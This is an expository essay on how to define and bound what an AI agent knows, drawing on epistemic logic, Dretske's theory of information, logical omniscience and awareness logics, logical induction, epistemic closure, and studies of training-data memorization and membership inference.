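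The random draws matter because agents also know things about themselves. Suppose a user asks the agent to propose ten or eleven o'clock for a call, and the random draws lead it to propose ten. The agent's message is now in its context, so it knows that it proposed ten. The weights and the user's messages don't determine which time it proposed. In practice nobody needs to save the draws for this, since a log of the agent's replies would show what it proposed.

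The weights are a bigger omission, because an ordinary log has nothing to replace them. Suppose Ben is well known enough that the press would report his leaving the company, that the model's training text would include the report, and that someone who has left never visits. Training produces weights w₁ if Ben has left and w₂ if he hasn't.

| Run | Ben's job | Weights | Who arrives | Input after training |
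|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has left | w₁ | Ann | Bell |
| 2 | Still employed | w₂ | Ann | Bell |
| 3 | Still employed | w₂ | Ben | Bell |

In run 1 the agent knows that the visitor is Ann, because no other run combines w₁ with a bell. But the log contains only the bell, and it is the same in run 3, where the visitor is Ben. The log by itself therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what the agent knows. The log is also the same in run 2, where the agent doesn't know who has come.

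### Whether training counts as information

The table's result depends on the weights varying from run to run. An investigator might reasonably object that there was only one model, with one set of weights, so every run considered possible should have those weights. Any two points with the same x would then have the same w, and the log alone would be an upper limit on what the agent knows after all.

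This choice causes a problem with facts such as "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal". If such a fact is true in every run, every agent in the system knows it, whatever its local state. That includes an untrained model with random weights, and the doorbell if we count it as an agent. Training contributes nothing to any agent's knowledge of the fact, so the definition doesn't help an investigator find out what this model learned.

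Training can affect whether a model knows a fact only if the fact is false in some runs. Suppose that in some runs the capital is Porto, the training text names Porto, and training leads to different weights. Weights trained on text naming Lisbon don't occur in those runs, so a model with those weights can rule them out. An untrained model can't, because its random weights are equally possible in either kind of run. Only the trained model knows the capital, because its local state differs from the untrained model's.

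But the runs must also not vary too freely. If the model has the same weights in some run where the capital is Porto, perhaps because the training text was out of date, then not even the trained model knows that Lisbon is the capital. This is rarely a problem for capitals, but it is a serious one for facts such as who works at a company, since people leave jobs after a model's training ends.

The framework doesn't determine which of these sets of runs to use, and Halpern and O'Neill acknowledge that it doesn't deal with where the runs come from. They write that in practice a simple set of rules, such as a security protocol or a program, generates the runs, and that translating the rules into runs forces people to think about which features of the system matter. That works well for a protocol because its designers have written down every permitted message. For a trained model, nobody has a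 comparable list of the ways the world might have been and the weights that training would have produced in each case.

### Proving that an agent did not know

The upper limit is most useful for showing ignorance. An investigator can prove that the agent didn't know φ by finding just one possible run with the same weights and inputs in which φ is false.

Halpern and O'Neill use the same idea to define secrecy. Agent j maintains total secrecy with respect to agent i if, whatever local state i is in, i cannot rule out any local state that j can have. Formally, Kᵢ(r, m) and Kⱼ(r′, m′) have at least one point in common for any two points (r, m) and (r′, m′) in the system.

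Equivalently, total secrecy means that i never knows any nontrivial statement that depends only on j's local state. A statement depends only on j's local state if j knows it whenever it is true, and it is nontrivial if it is false somewhere in the system.

Ben doesn't have this kind of secrecy from the office agent. The agent never learns from the bell that he has arrived, since the visitor could be Ann. But as long as the bell is silent, it knows that he hasn't, even though nothing in its log mentions him. An organization that wants to keep something from an agent therefore can't just remove the messages that mention it. It also has to consider what the remaining messages, and the gaps between them, rule out.

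Total secrecy is usually too strong a requirement. In a synchronous system it is often impossible, because an agent with a clock can rule out any state that another agent can be in only at other times. Halpern and O'Neill therefore define weaker kinds of secrecy, including one that protects only a chosen part of j's state.

Some definitions of secrecy are also too easy to satisfy. Suppose Ben visits on one morning in a hundred and Ann visits on all the others. After the bell rings, the agent doesn't know that Ann is there, but it would be right to be 99% sure. Halpern and O'Neill make the same point about anonymity, which gives little protection to someone an observer can identify with a probability of 0.99. Their stricter definitions use probabilities as well as possibilities. A proof that the agent didn't know something may matter less to an investigator than it seems, because a sensible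 agent would often act on much weaker grounds than knowledge.

### Dretske's definition of information

The philosopher Fred Dretske reached a similar account by asking what a signal must be like for someone to learn a fact from it. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) summarizes the theory from his book of two years earlier. In the definition, r is a signal, s is the thing it is about, F is some property, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities.

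*A signal r carries the information that s is F if the conditional probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.*

The book illustrates k with a shell game in which two players know that a peanut is under one of four shells. The first player has already turned over shells 1 and 2, found them empty and put them back. The second player then arrives, without hearing about this, and together they turn over shell 3, which is also empty. Both receive the same signal at the same moment, but it carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4 only for the first player, since for the second the peanut could still be under 1, 2 or 4.

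The definition is easy to state in terms of runs. If there are finitely many runs and each has some chance of occurring, "probability 1 given r and k" means "true in every run compatible with r and k". The second condition adds that the signal must provide new information. The agent can learn from the bell that Ann has arrived only if its other knowledge rules out Ben and doesn't already establish that Ann is there.

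Using k to explain how people come to know things is awkward because k is itself knowledge. Dretske responds by applying the definition again to whatever is in k. The first player learned from earlier signals that shells 1 and 2 are empty, so we can ask what information those signals carried, and repeat the question for any knowledge they depended on. The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a blog post, suggests dropping k altogether. Turning over all the shells, one after another, would count as a single long signal, and that whole signal would reveal where the peanut is. The post treats general rules in the same way. If someone infers fire from smoke, the complete signal includes both the smoke and the past experiences that taught them the connection.

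This suggestion directly supports the case for completeness by replacing knowledge with an input history, but it has two difficulties. First, the long signal would carry the location of the peanut even to a player who had forgotten about shells 1 and 2, whereas k includes only what the receiver still knows. Second, the history has to start somewhere. In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Scarantino writes that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody has worked out in detail how to trace k back to signals that depend on no earlier knowledge. For a language model, the history goes back through the context and the training text to a learning procedure and random starting weights. Those weights contain nothing about Lisbon or Ben, but together with the learning procedure they determine what the model retains from the text.

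### How certain a signal must be

Dretske has several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones without showing it to us, we have excellent reason to bet on red, but we don't know that it is red. A threshold below 1 would also mean that information could get lost along a chain of signals even though no single step lost it. If the threshold were 90%, and A's message reached C through B with 91% certainty at each step, C's certainty about the original fact could fall below 90%. Anyone who relies on a summary of a summary faces the same problem.

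Scarantino objects that hardly any real signal meets the demand for certainty. A doorbell doesn't make it certain that there is a visitor, because children sometimes ring and run away. On his alternative theory, a signal carries information about something whenever it changes that thing's probability, relative to some background data. The amount of information is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Suppose it is equally likely that Ann comes, that Ben comes and that nobody does. If the bell raises the probability that Ann has come from 1/3 to 1/2, it carries log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58, bits of information. This seems a better description of what the agent gains from the bell, but it measures evidence, and an investigator would still need to work out how much evidence is enough for knowledge.

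Dretske argues in defense that we always treat some conditions as fixed. A voltmeter's spring could suddenly weaken, but we ignore this possibility when we say the pointer shows the voltage. If we counted every logical possibility, we could never learn anything from an instrument, just as no refrigerator would be empty if we counted the air molecules in it. Fixing these "channel conditions" has the same role as choosing the runs, and Dretske admits that the choice of which conditions to fix is partly pragmatic.

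A later paper, Dretske's *Epistemology and Information*, describes eight employees who draw lots for an unpleasant job and send their employer a note naming the person chosen. The draw generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and if the notes are always accurate, all 3 bits reach the employer. But suppose the employees have agreed to write "Herman" if the lot falls on Barbara, who is in poor health. A note naming Herman then leaves two equally likely candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the employer can't learn from it that Herman was chosen, even if he was. A quarter of all notes will name Herman, so the average loss is 0.25 bits, and 2.75 bits get through.

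A note that names Nancy is a harder case. Such a note is always right, so perhaps the employer can know from it that Nancy was chosen. Yet the employer would have believed a misleading note about Herman just as readily, and some philosophers would say that nobody gains knowledge by trusting a source like that. Dretske took the first view in the 1981 book, but in this paper he leaves the question open and describes it as a choice about which events make up the channel. He thinks we can use communication theory to express such choices but not to make them.

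Under the runs-and-systems definition, an employer with a note naming Nancy knows that Nancy was chosen, because she was chosen at every point where the employer has such a note. The definition applies to each local state separately. An office agent that trusts every memo it gets therefore has knowledge, under this definition, from the accurate kinds of memo, even if it would also have believed the inaccurate ones.

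Dretske adds a condition that the framework lacks. On his account, knowledge is belief caused by the information, so the feature of the signal that carries the information must produce the belief. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. If any knock would have convinced us that it was our friend, we don't know that it was, even though the right pattern reached our ears. The agent that replies "Lisbon" only because its context mentions no other city also fails this condition.

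Dretske also allows that an agent can take in information without forming a belief from it. A person who glances around a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without believing that there are 28, because a glance is too short to count them. Similarly, the office agent could have taken in the closing time in its appendix without coming to believe it.

### Information that nobody uses

In the online series *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), Alex Flint, a writer on AI alignment, asks what it would mean, in terms of physics, for knowledge to build up in one part of a closed physical system. Flint does not assume that the system contains an agent.

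One candidate is mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. The mutual information between X and Y is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is zero if X and Y are independent. If an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places and a computer's memory records the place without error, the mutual information between the place and the record is 3 bits. Mutual information depends on how X and Y vary together over many possible runs, so we can't calculate it from a single snapshot, and the choice of runs matters here as well.

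Flint's counterexample is a computer in a shipping container that uses a camera to find an object and store its location. As the computer works, the mutual information between its memory and the object's location rises, as it should. But light from the object also hits the computer's case. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, and over time the case acquires a microscopic imprint that depends on where the object is. In principle, the case could have as much mutual information with the location as the memory does, yet it seems absurd to say that the case knows where the object is. Flint infers that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because it must also be useful and accessible.

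Readers of the posts replied that the case may hold much less information than the example suggests. Only an extremely fine measurement could detect its imprint, while a much cruder one could still read the computer's memory. The imprint also depends on everything else that has affected the case, such as heat and stray light. One reader compared this to a code that combines a message with a random key. Suppose the object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a fair coin is tossed. A mark appears on the case only if the object is on the left and the coin shows heads, or the object is on the right and the coin shows tails. Someone who sees only the mark learns nothing about where the object is, since both places remain equally likely, but someone who has also seen the coin can work out the location exactly. What an observer can learn from the mark therefore depends on what else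 they know, as with the empty shell.

Noise weakens the example but doesn't refute it. The influences on a real case usually wouldn't hide the location as completely as the coin does. We can also replace the case with photographic film, which takes a very clear imprint but still doesn't seem to know anything when it sits in a closed box.

The better reply is that the computer has no access to the information in its case. A commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a later post in Flint's series, describes information as a limit on action. A medieval smith may want to treat iron differently depending on its composition, but he has to treat two kinds the same way if he can't tell them apart. Similarly, an agent in the same local state at two points can't deliberately act differently at them. The broken bonds in the computer's case have no effect on what the computer does,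 so they are outside its local state and add nothing to its knowledge. This solves the problem for the computer, but it assumes we have already decided what the agent is. If we counted the case as an agent, with its bonds as its local state, it would know the location under the definition.

Flint tries to avoid that assumption by testing for effects on behavior. Suppose a computer-driven go-kart has used its camera to prepare for a right turn. If we suddenly replace the turn with a left one, the kart will do worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. Its preparations show that it had acquired some knowledge of the track. A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, so the swap makes no difference to it. If we add sensors to the simpler kart and a hard drive that records everything they detect, it will have more mutual information with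 the track than the first kart does, but it will still drive the same way after the swap. By this test, the recording adds nothing to what the kart knows. The office agent would be in a similar position if it had saved the appendix but booked the notary exactly as it would have without the appendix.

But the test can also miss knowledge. Flint describes a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, yet it would be strange to deny that knowledge was accumulating on board. A reader answered that the same could be said of the go-kart's hard drive, because someone could remove it and find accurate recordings of the track. On this view, we should separate what an object contains from what a particular agent can get out of it. The two examples then differ mainly in how much work is left before the information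 can be used. A navigator can steer by the map at once, while the kart's computer would first have to calculate the track's shape from raw sensor data.

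## Consequences an agent could draw and consequences it has drawn

An agent can hold all the information that determines an answer and still need years of computing time to find it. RSA-896 is a 270-digit product of two primes. RSA Security began publishing such numbers as a challenge in 1991, according to Scientific American. On September 19, 2026, a researcher at Anthropic factored this one with the help of the company's model Claude. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two primes, each 135 digits long, which can be checked with one multiplication. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

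In epistemic logic, everyone who had RSA-896 on file before that day already implicitly knew its two prime factors, because the number has the same factors in every possible situation.

### Logical omniscience

This way of defining knowledge goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, which stated it in terms of the worlds an agent considers possible. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, state two of its consequences, writing Kφ for "the agent knows φ":

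- (Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ
- If φ is valid, so is Kφ.

Suppose an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible. If it knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then both are true in all of those worlds, so ψ is too, and the agent knows ψ. The agent also knows every logical truth, since a logical truth holds in every world. It therefore knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Logicians call this property logical omniscience.

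Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, cite a 1964 review that called Hintikka's notions "much too strong" and a later paper that described real people as "logically obtuse". They also quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who argued that computation makes no sense as an activity for an agent that already has every consequence. Such an agent would have no reason to run a factoring program. If an investigator describes agents by every consequence they could draw, the agent that spent ten days factoring the number looks the same as one that only filed it.

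Hintikka mentioned but didn't favor another reading, in which K stands for what follows from the agent's knowledge. On this reading, the logic describes implicit knowledge well but leaves explicit knowledge undefined, so an investigator who wants to define it has to add something to the log.

### Partial situations and awareness

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) defines the two kinds of belief separately. Its logic uses situations, which are like possible worlds except that a sentence can be true, false, neither or both in them. Let S be the set of situations that the agent's beliefs allow, and W the set of ordinary worlds compatible with at least one of those situations.

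- Explicit belief: Bα holds if α is true in every situation in S.
- Implicit belief: Lα holds if α is true in every world in W.

This removes many of the unwanted logical truths. "The notary is in or the notary is out" is true in every world, but not in a situation that doesn't include the notary, so an agent can fail to believe it explicitly.

The definition works less well for missed inferences. Suppose the agent explicitly believes "the signing was in Lisbon" and "either the signing was not in Lisbon or the meeting is in Lisbon". Under the definition, it can fail to believe that the meeting is in Lisbon only if it allows a situation in which the signing both was and was not in Lisbon. That is a strange explanation for an agent that never combined its two memos.

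Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, instead added a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. If 𝒜 is that list, the agent explicitly knows φ when

Kφ is true and φ ∈ 𝒜.

In words, φ must follow from the agent's information, and the agent must also have φ in mind. The office agent had the notary's closing time in its context but never used it. We can describe this by leaving the closing time off the awareness list, although we can't tell from the log what belongs on that list.

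Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, show that Fagin and Halpern's definition can also credit an agent with too much knowledge. Two students take a geometry exam that asks whether angle x is 30 degrees. The proof uses the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. Both students have learned the rule, but the second doesn't think of it and gets stuck. On this definition she still explicitly knows the answer, because it follows from what she has learned and the exam question has made her aware of the sentence "angle x is 30 degrees". An investigator who asks the office agent "Is the meeting in Lisbon?" similarly risks crediting it with an answer it hasn't worked out.

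Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to add a second relation between worlds. The ordinary relation (∼) links worlds that the agent can't tell apart with the information it has. The new one, awareness-equivalence (≈), links two worlds if the agent is aware of the same basic statements in both and each of those statements has the same truth value in both. An agent explicitly knows φ if it is aware of φ and φ is true in every world reachable from the actual one by some chain of ≈ and ∼ steps.

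For the second student, the actual world is awareness-equivalent to one where the two angles don't add up to 60 degrees, because she isn't considering their sum. A ∼ step from that world leads to another where x isn't 30 degrees, so she doesn't explicitly know that x is 30 degrees. The first student is aware of the sum, which blocks the first step.

The refinement accounts for ideas an agent lacks, but not for the limited effort it can put into reasoning. Kubono and Tojo deliberately exclude the chess player who knows the rules perfectly but overlooks a checkmate. Under their definition, an agent that is aware of every relevant statement still counts as knowing the conclusion, no matter how long the proof is.

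### Belief bases

A belief base is a list of the sentences an agent holds, and it is the closest thing in this literature to an input log. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini 2018) defines a base Bᵢ for each agent i, and also a context, which is the set of all states compatible with what the agents take for granted in common.

- Explicit belief: Eᵢα holds if α ∈ Bᵢ.
- Implicit belief: Iᵢφ holds if φ is true in every state in the context that makes all of Bᵢ true.

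Suppose the office agent's base contains the two memos. The agent then implicitly believes that the meeting is in Lisbon, and this belief becomes explicit once the agent adds it to the base. The agent also implicitly believes that the meeting is in Portugal's capital, but only if the context is limited to states in which Lisbon is the capital. The context thus supplies background facts that a language model would have to get from its weights.

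de Lima, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2023), in *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing*, identify an agent's local state with its belief base. One of their examples shows how much a short base can imply. Three committee members each vote in secret for one of three candidates. Member 1 may not vote for candidate 1, because they have written a paper together, and the same goes for member 2 and candidate 2, and for member 3 and candidate 3. Any candidate with at least one vote gets an interview. The committee announces that candidates 2 and 3 have interviews and candidate 1 does not.

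Member 1, who voted for candidate 2, can now work out the other ballots. Member 2 couldn't vote for candidate 2, and candidate 1 got no votes, so member 2 chose candidate 3. By the same reasoning, member 3 chose candidate 2. But members 2 and 3 can't tell whether member 1 voted for candidate 2 or candidate 3. Member 1's base contains only the rules, the results and one vote, but together these imply all three votes.

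A log lists only what arrived, so using it as the base assumes that the agent took in everything listed. The definition of explicit belief is also very sensitive to wording. A base can contain "the meeting is in Lisbon and starts at ten" without containing "the meeting is in Lisbon", and then the agent wouldn't explicitly believe the shorter sentence.

### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

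In 1994, Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed adding the agent's method of reasoning. Their algorithmic knowledge framework gives the agent an algorithm A that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to a question about φ. The agent explicitly knows φ if

A(φ) = "Yes".

The algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows φ and "No" only when it doesn't. For example, suppose we ask an agent that has RSA-896 stored whether the number's smaller prime factor ends in 9. If the agent's algorithm stops after an hour on one machine, it will answer "?", but with the hardware and time that Weis used, it could answer "Yes".

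Yes-or-no questions can also overstate what an agent could have used when it acted, because a question can contain information the agent could not have found itself. If we ask the first agent whether a particular 135-digit number divides RSA-896, it can do the division and correctly say yes. By this definition, it explicitly knew that the number was a factor, even though it could never have found the number.

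The framework also allows any algorithm, so by itself it implies almost nothing about what agents know. Halpern and Pucella prove a similar result for awareness, algorithms, plain lists of known sentences and models with impossible worlds. Each approach can describe an agent that knows exactly the sentences on any finite list we choose, provided we allow models in which the agent considers no ordinary world possible. An investigator who wants to find out what a particular agent has worked out therefore needs evidence about that agent, such as measurements of the inferences language models make, because none of these logics can supply it.

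### Deriving a secret from three messages

Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, studies agents that reason by applying written rules. If O is the set of the agent's observations and D the set of rules, the agent explicitly knows φ when O ⊢_D φ, meaning that φ can be derived from the observations using the rules. Pucella's main example is the Dolev-Yao adversary, a standard model of an eavesdropper in computer security. It can take messages apart and decrypt them with the right key, but it can't break encryption.

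We write encr(m, k) for message m encrypted with key k, inv(k) for the key that decrypts it, and conc(m₁, m₂) for two messages joined together. The adversary has four rules:

- recv(m) ▷ has(m). It has whatever it receives.
- has(inv(k)), has(encr(m, k)) ▷ has(m). It can decrypt a message if it has the decryption key.
- has(conc(m₁, m₂)) ▷ has(m₁). It can extract the first part of a joined message.
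- has(conc(m₁, m₂)) ▷ has(m₂). It can extract the second part.

Suppose the adversary's log has three entries: encr(m, k₁), encr(inv(k₁), k₂) and inv(k₂). The secret m is encrypted under k₁. The key that decrypts it, inv(k₁), is encrypted under k₂, and the key that decrypts that second message, inv(k₂), is in the log unencrypted.

1. By the first rule, the adversary has all three messages.
2. It uses inv(k₂) to decrypt encr(inv(k₁), k₂), which gives it inv(k₁).
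3. It uses inv(k₁) to decrypt encr(m, k₁), which gives it m.

No log entry contains m in readable form. The derivation needs every entry, since it fails if any one of them is removed.

| Entry removed | What the adversary can still derive | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| inv(k₂) | Nothing beyond the two encrypted messages | inv(k₁) and m |
| encr(inv(k₁), k₂) | Nothing beyond the other two messages | inv(k₁) and m |
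| encr(m, k₁) | inv(k₁) | m |

In the notation of provenance polynomials, m has the single term r₁·r₂·r₃, with one variable for each entry. The order in which the entries arrive doesn't change the final result, but it affects when the adversary learns m. If the encrypted secret arrives on Monday and inv(k₂) on Friday, the adversary can't read Monday's message until Friday. An investigator therefore can't judge what an agent could learn from an entry without looking at later entries too.

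The removals affect explicit knowledge more than implicit knowledge. Suppose the adversary has the public key k₁, and only one message could have produced encr(m, k₁). Then m is the same in every situation compatible with the adversary's state, so the adversary implicitly knows m even without inv(k₁). The rules describe the limits on what the adversary can derive, and encryption is useful because of those limits.

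Rules like these can become outdated. A Dolev-Yao adversary never calculates a decryption key from a public one. If k₁ is an 896-bit RSA key, that assumption no longer holds for an attacker with hardware like Weis's, and we would need to add a rule from has(k₁) to has(inv(k₁)). Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged that non-quantum computers still could not factor the much longer RSA-2048. For a language model, nobody has a set of inference rules to update.

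### The cost of computing closure

No agent could write down its closure, because the set is infinite. "The meeting is in Lisbon" alone implies "the meeting is in Lisbon or Oslo", "the meeting is in Lisbon or Oslo or Madrid" and so on. A more reasonable demand is that the agent can tell whether any given sentence follows.

Even that can take a lot of computation. For n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 facts. There are better methods than checking them all, but Halpern and Pucella note that deciding whether a sentence is a logical truth is co-NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time on some cases. Beliefs about other agents' beliefs make the problem harder. Lorini proves that deciding whether a sentence of his logic can be true is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but the best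 known methods can still take exponential time.

Klassen and colleagues therefore classify beliefs by the effort needed to reach them. In their logic, Bₖα means roughly that the agent can confirm α with at most k units of effort, where each unit allows one more nested split into cases. An agent that believes "the signing was in Lisbon" and "if the signing was in Lisbon, so is the meeting" can conclude "the meeting is in Lisbon" without a split, so that conclusion is at level 0. Now suppose the agent knows that Ann will attend if the meeting is in the morning, and also if it isn't. It has to consider both cases to conclude that she will attend, so this belief is at level 1.

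It is more useful for the investigator to ask how much effort the agent would have needed to work something out than whether it could have known it. Finding the meeting place took one easy step, so a competent agent should have done it. Factoring RSA-896 would have taken 30 GPU-years. But the levels describe what an agent would believe if it made the effort, and the investigator still has to find out how much effort it made.

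### Beliefs that improve through computation alone

Suppose the office agent runs a factoring program on RSA-896 and gets the two primes. The log includes program output, so it gains a new entry. But this entry contains no new fact about the outside world, and anyone with the earlier log and enough hardware could have produced it. If the model combines its two memos without using a tool, its explicit knowledge grows in the same way, but the log may not change.

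An agent can become more or less confident of a consequence before proving it. Probability theory handles this badly because it has a form of logical omniscience. If A implies B, the probability of B must be at least that of A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact then follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. The example comes from *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of their *Logical Induction* (2016).

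Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. On day n, the reasoner gives each sentence φ a price ℙₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A slower process proves theorems and adds them to a growing list, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …. Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market.

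For example, suppose the reasoner prices a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, for one large n after another. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share each day gains about 40 cents per share on average. To stop this, the reasoner has to lower its prices to about 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

One of the resulting theorems is that if a program can efficiently generate a sequence of provable sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then the probability ℙₙ(φₙ) assigned to φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of φₙ appears much later than day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. A reasoner can therefore be rightly confident of a consequence that it hasn't derived, which the division into implicit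 and explicit knowledge doesn't capture well.

The number RSA-896 ends in 1, so its two prime factors must end in 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9. Before September 2026, a sensible reasoner would have put the chance that the smaller prime ends in 9 at about one in four. Both primes do end in 9, so the probability is now 1, although the information in the original number hasn't changed.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem-proving process, but they acknowledge that theirs uses resources inefficiently and has no way of selecting which questions to work on. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. Logical induction is a standard for reasoning under limits and doesn't describe how language models work. Still, it shows that an investigator needs to know both what an agent had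 received and how much computing it had done by the time it acted.

### Whether a correct inference always gives knowledge

Some philosophers deny that an agent must know a consequence it has correctly drawn from what it knows. This debate is about epistemic closure. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the principle that if you know P, and believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q. This is much weaker than logical omniscience, since it covers only conclusions that someone has drawn. Most philosophers accept some version of it, because deduction seems an obvious way to extend what we know.

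Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske rejected the principle that you know whatever you know to follow from what you know. Nozick proposed in 1981 that you know P only if you wouldn't believe P if it were false. You know that you have hands, because if you had lost them in an accident you would have noticed. Having hands implies that you aren't a handless brain in a vat, fed with artificial experiences. But if you were such a brain, you would still believe that you weren't, so you don't know that you aren't. Nozick then restricted the test to the method by which you formed the belief. A grandmother who sees that her grandson looks well knows that he is, even if her family would have lied to her had he been ill.

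Dretske's best-known example is a zebra at the zoo. You see that the animal is a zebra, which implies that it isn't a mule disguised as one. But a disguised mule would look the same, and you have done nothing to rule it out. Dretske concludes that you know it is a zebra but not that it isn't a disguised mule.

The office agent is in a similar position with Memo 1. Suppose the memo is correct and would have named the right city if the signing had been elsewhere. The agent can then know that the signing was in Lisbon. It follows that "Lisbon" is not a misprint for some other city. But the agent would have believed the memo even if "Lisbon" had been a misprint. On Nozick's and Dretske's accounts, the agent therefore doesn't know that "Lisbon" is not a misprint, even if it has correctly deduced this.

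Defenders of closure reply that such views allow very odd statements, such as "I know I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat." Alspector-Kelly thinks the statement may sound odd because the speaker is talking about himself. Suppose a couple read in a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While the wife gets coffee, the husband checks that the timetable hasn't changed. He can sensibly say that she knows when the train leaves, even though only he has ruled out a change.

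Another objection is harder for Nozick and Dretske to answer. From "it's a zebra" we can infer "it's a zebra or it isn't a disguised mule". Since no zebra is a disguised mule, this is logically equivalent to "it isn't a disguised mule". Both philosophers accepted that we still have knowledge after adding an "or" to something we know, or replacing it with an equivalent sentence. It follows that someone who knows it's a zebra can also know it isn't a disguised mule by this reasoning, which both denied, so their accounts are inconsistent as they stand.

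Jäger (2004) argues in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure* that Dretske's definition of information causes him a further problem. If a signal makes it certain that the animal is a zebra, it must also make it certain that the animal isn't a disguised mule, because a consequence is at least as probable as what implies it. The definition also requires that the consequence wasn't certain beforehand, and Jäger points out that Dretske must accept that it wasn't, since he agrees with skeptics that we can't be certain such possibilities are false. By Dretske's definition, the signal therefore carries the information that the animal isn't a disguised mule, which he says no signal of this kind can carry.

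A popular alternative keeps closure by requiring knowledge to be safe, meaning roughly that the belief couldn't easily have been false. If zoos practically never disguise mules, the belief that this animal isn't a disguised mule is safe. But it would be just as safe if you believed it because an astrologer told you, so safety alone can't explain what the inference contributes.

Other defenders say that you already knew from general knowledge about zoos that the animal wasn't a disguised mule. The closure principle then holds, but you didn't gain the knowledge through the inference. Likewise, the office agent's knowledge that Memo 1 isn't a misprint would have to come from somewhere other than Memo 1, such as its experience with earlier memos or what it learned about office documents in training. An investigator who attributed this knowledge to Memo 1 would be wrong about its source.

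These disputes don't affect ordinary conclusions such as the place of the meeting, since those who reject closure agree that inference usually extends knowledge. Conclusions with many premises raise a more practical concern. Suppose a log has fifty memos, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct. The chance that all fifty are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Even if we would say the agent knows what each memo says, it would be risky to say it knows a conclusion that depends on all of them.

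## The training corpus as a record of what a model knows

The office agent's log couldn't account for its model's knowledge that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. If we add the training corpus, which is all the text used to train the model, the record can account for that knowledge and is complete in a loose sense.

But to use the corpus as a record, an investigator must also assume that the model learned what is in it (uptake) and that the model doesn't know what a search of it fails to find. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly with exact wording, which is easier to check than knowledge of facts.

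### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization means storing particular training items in the weights, beyond the general patterns learned from them. Extraction means getting a model to output an item from its training data. Membership inference means using the model's behavior to work out whether an item was in the training data. A common way to do this is to measure the model's error in predicting the item, and to conclude that the model was trained on it if the error is below some cutoff.

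Suppose the sixty-page appendix was in the corpus. Memorization is how much of its particular content the weights hold, extraction is whether the model will reproduce it, and membership inference is whether anyone could tell that the model had seen it. These can differ, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found in *How much do language models memorize?* For some of their small models, membership inference scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but they could extract none of the training text.

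A model can also output a training item without having stored it. In one of their examples, a training item asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that is good enough at arithmetic would produce the answer whether or not it had seen the item.

None of these measures tests knowledge. A model might recite the appendix and still get the notary's closing time wrong when asked. It might also know the closing time from the notary's website without being able to recite any of the appendix.

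### How much the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues measure memorization by compression. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each one. If a model gives a whole passage x the probability p(x), a suitable code can store the passage in about −log₂ p(x) bits. A good model shortens most passages simply because it has learned the language, so the researchers compare it with a reference model that stands for the general patterns. For ordinary text, this is a model trained on much more data. The memorized amount is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference:

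log₂ max{p(x), p_ref(x)} − log₂ p_ref(x).

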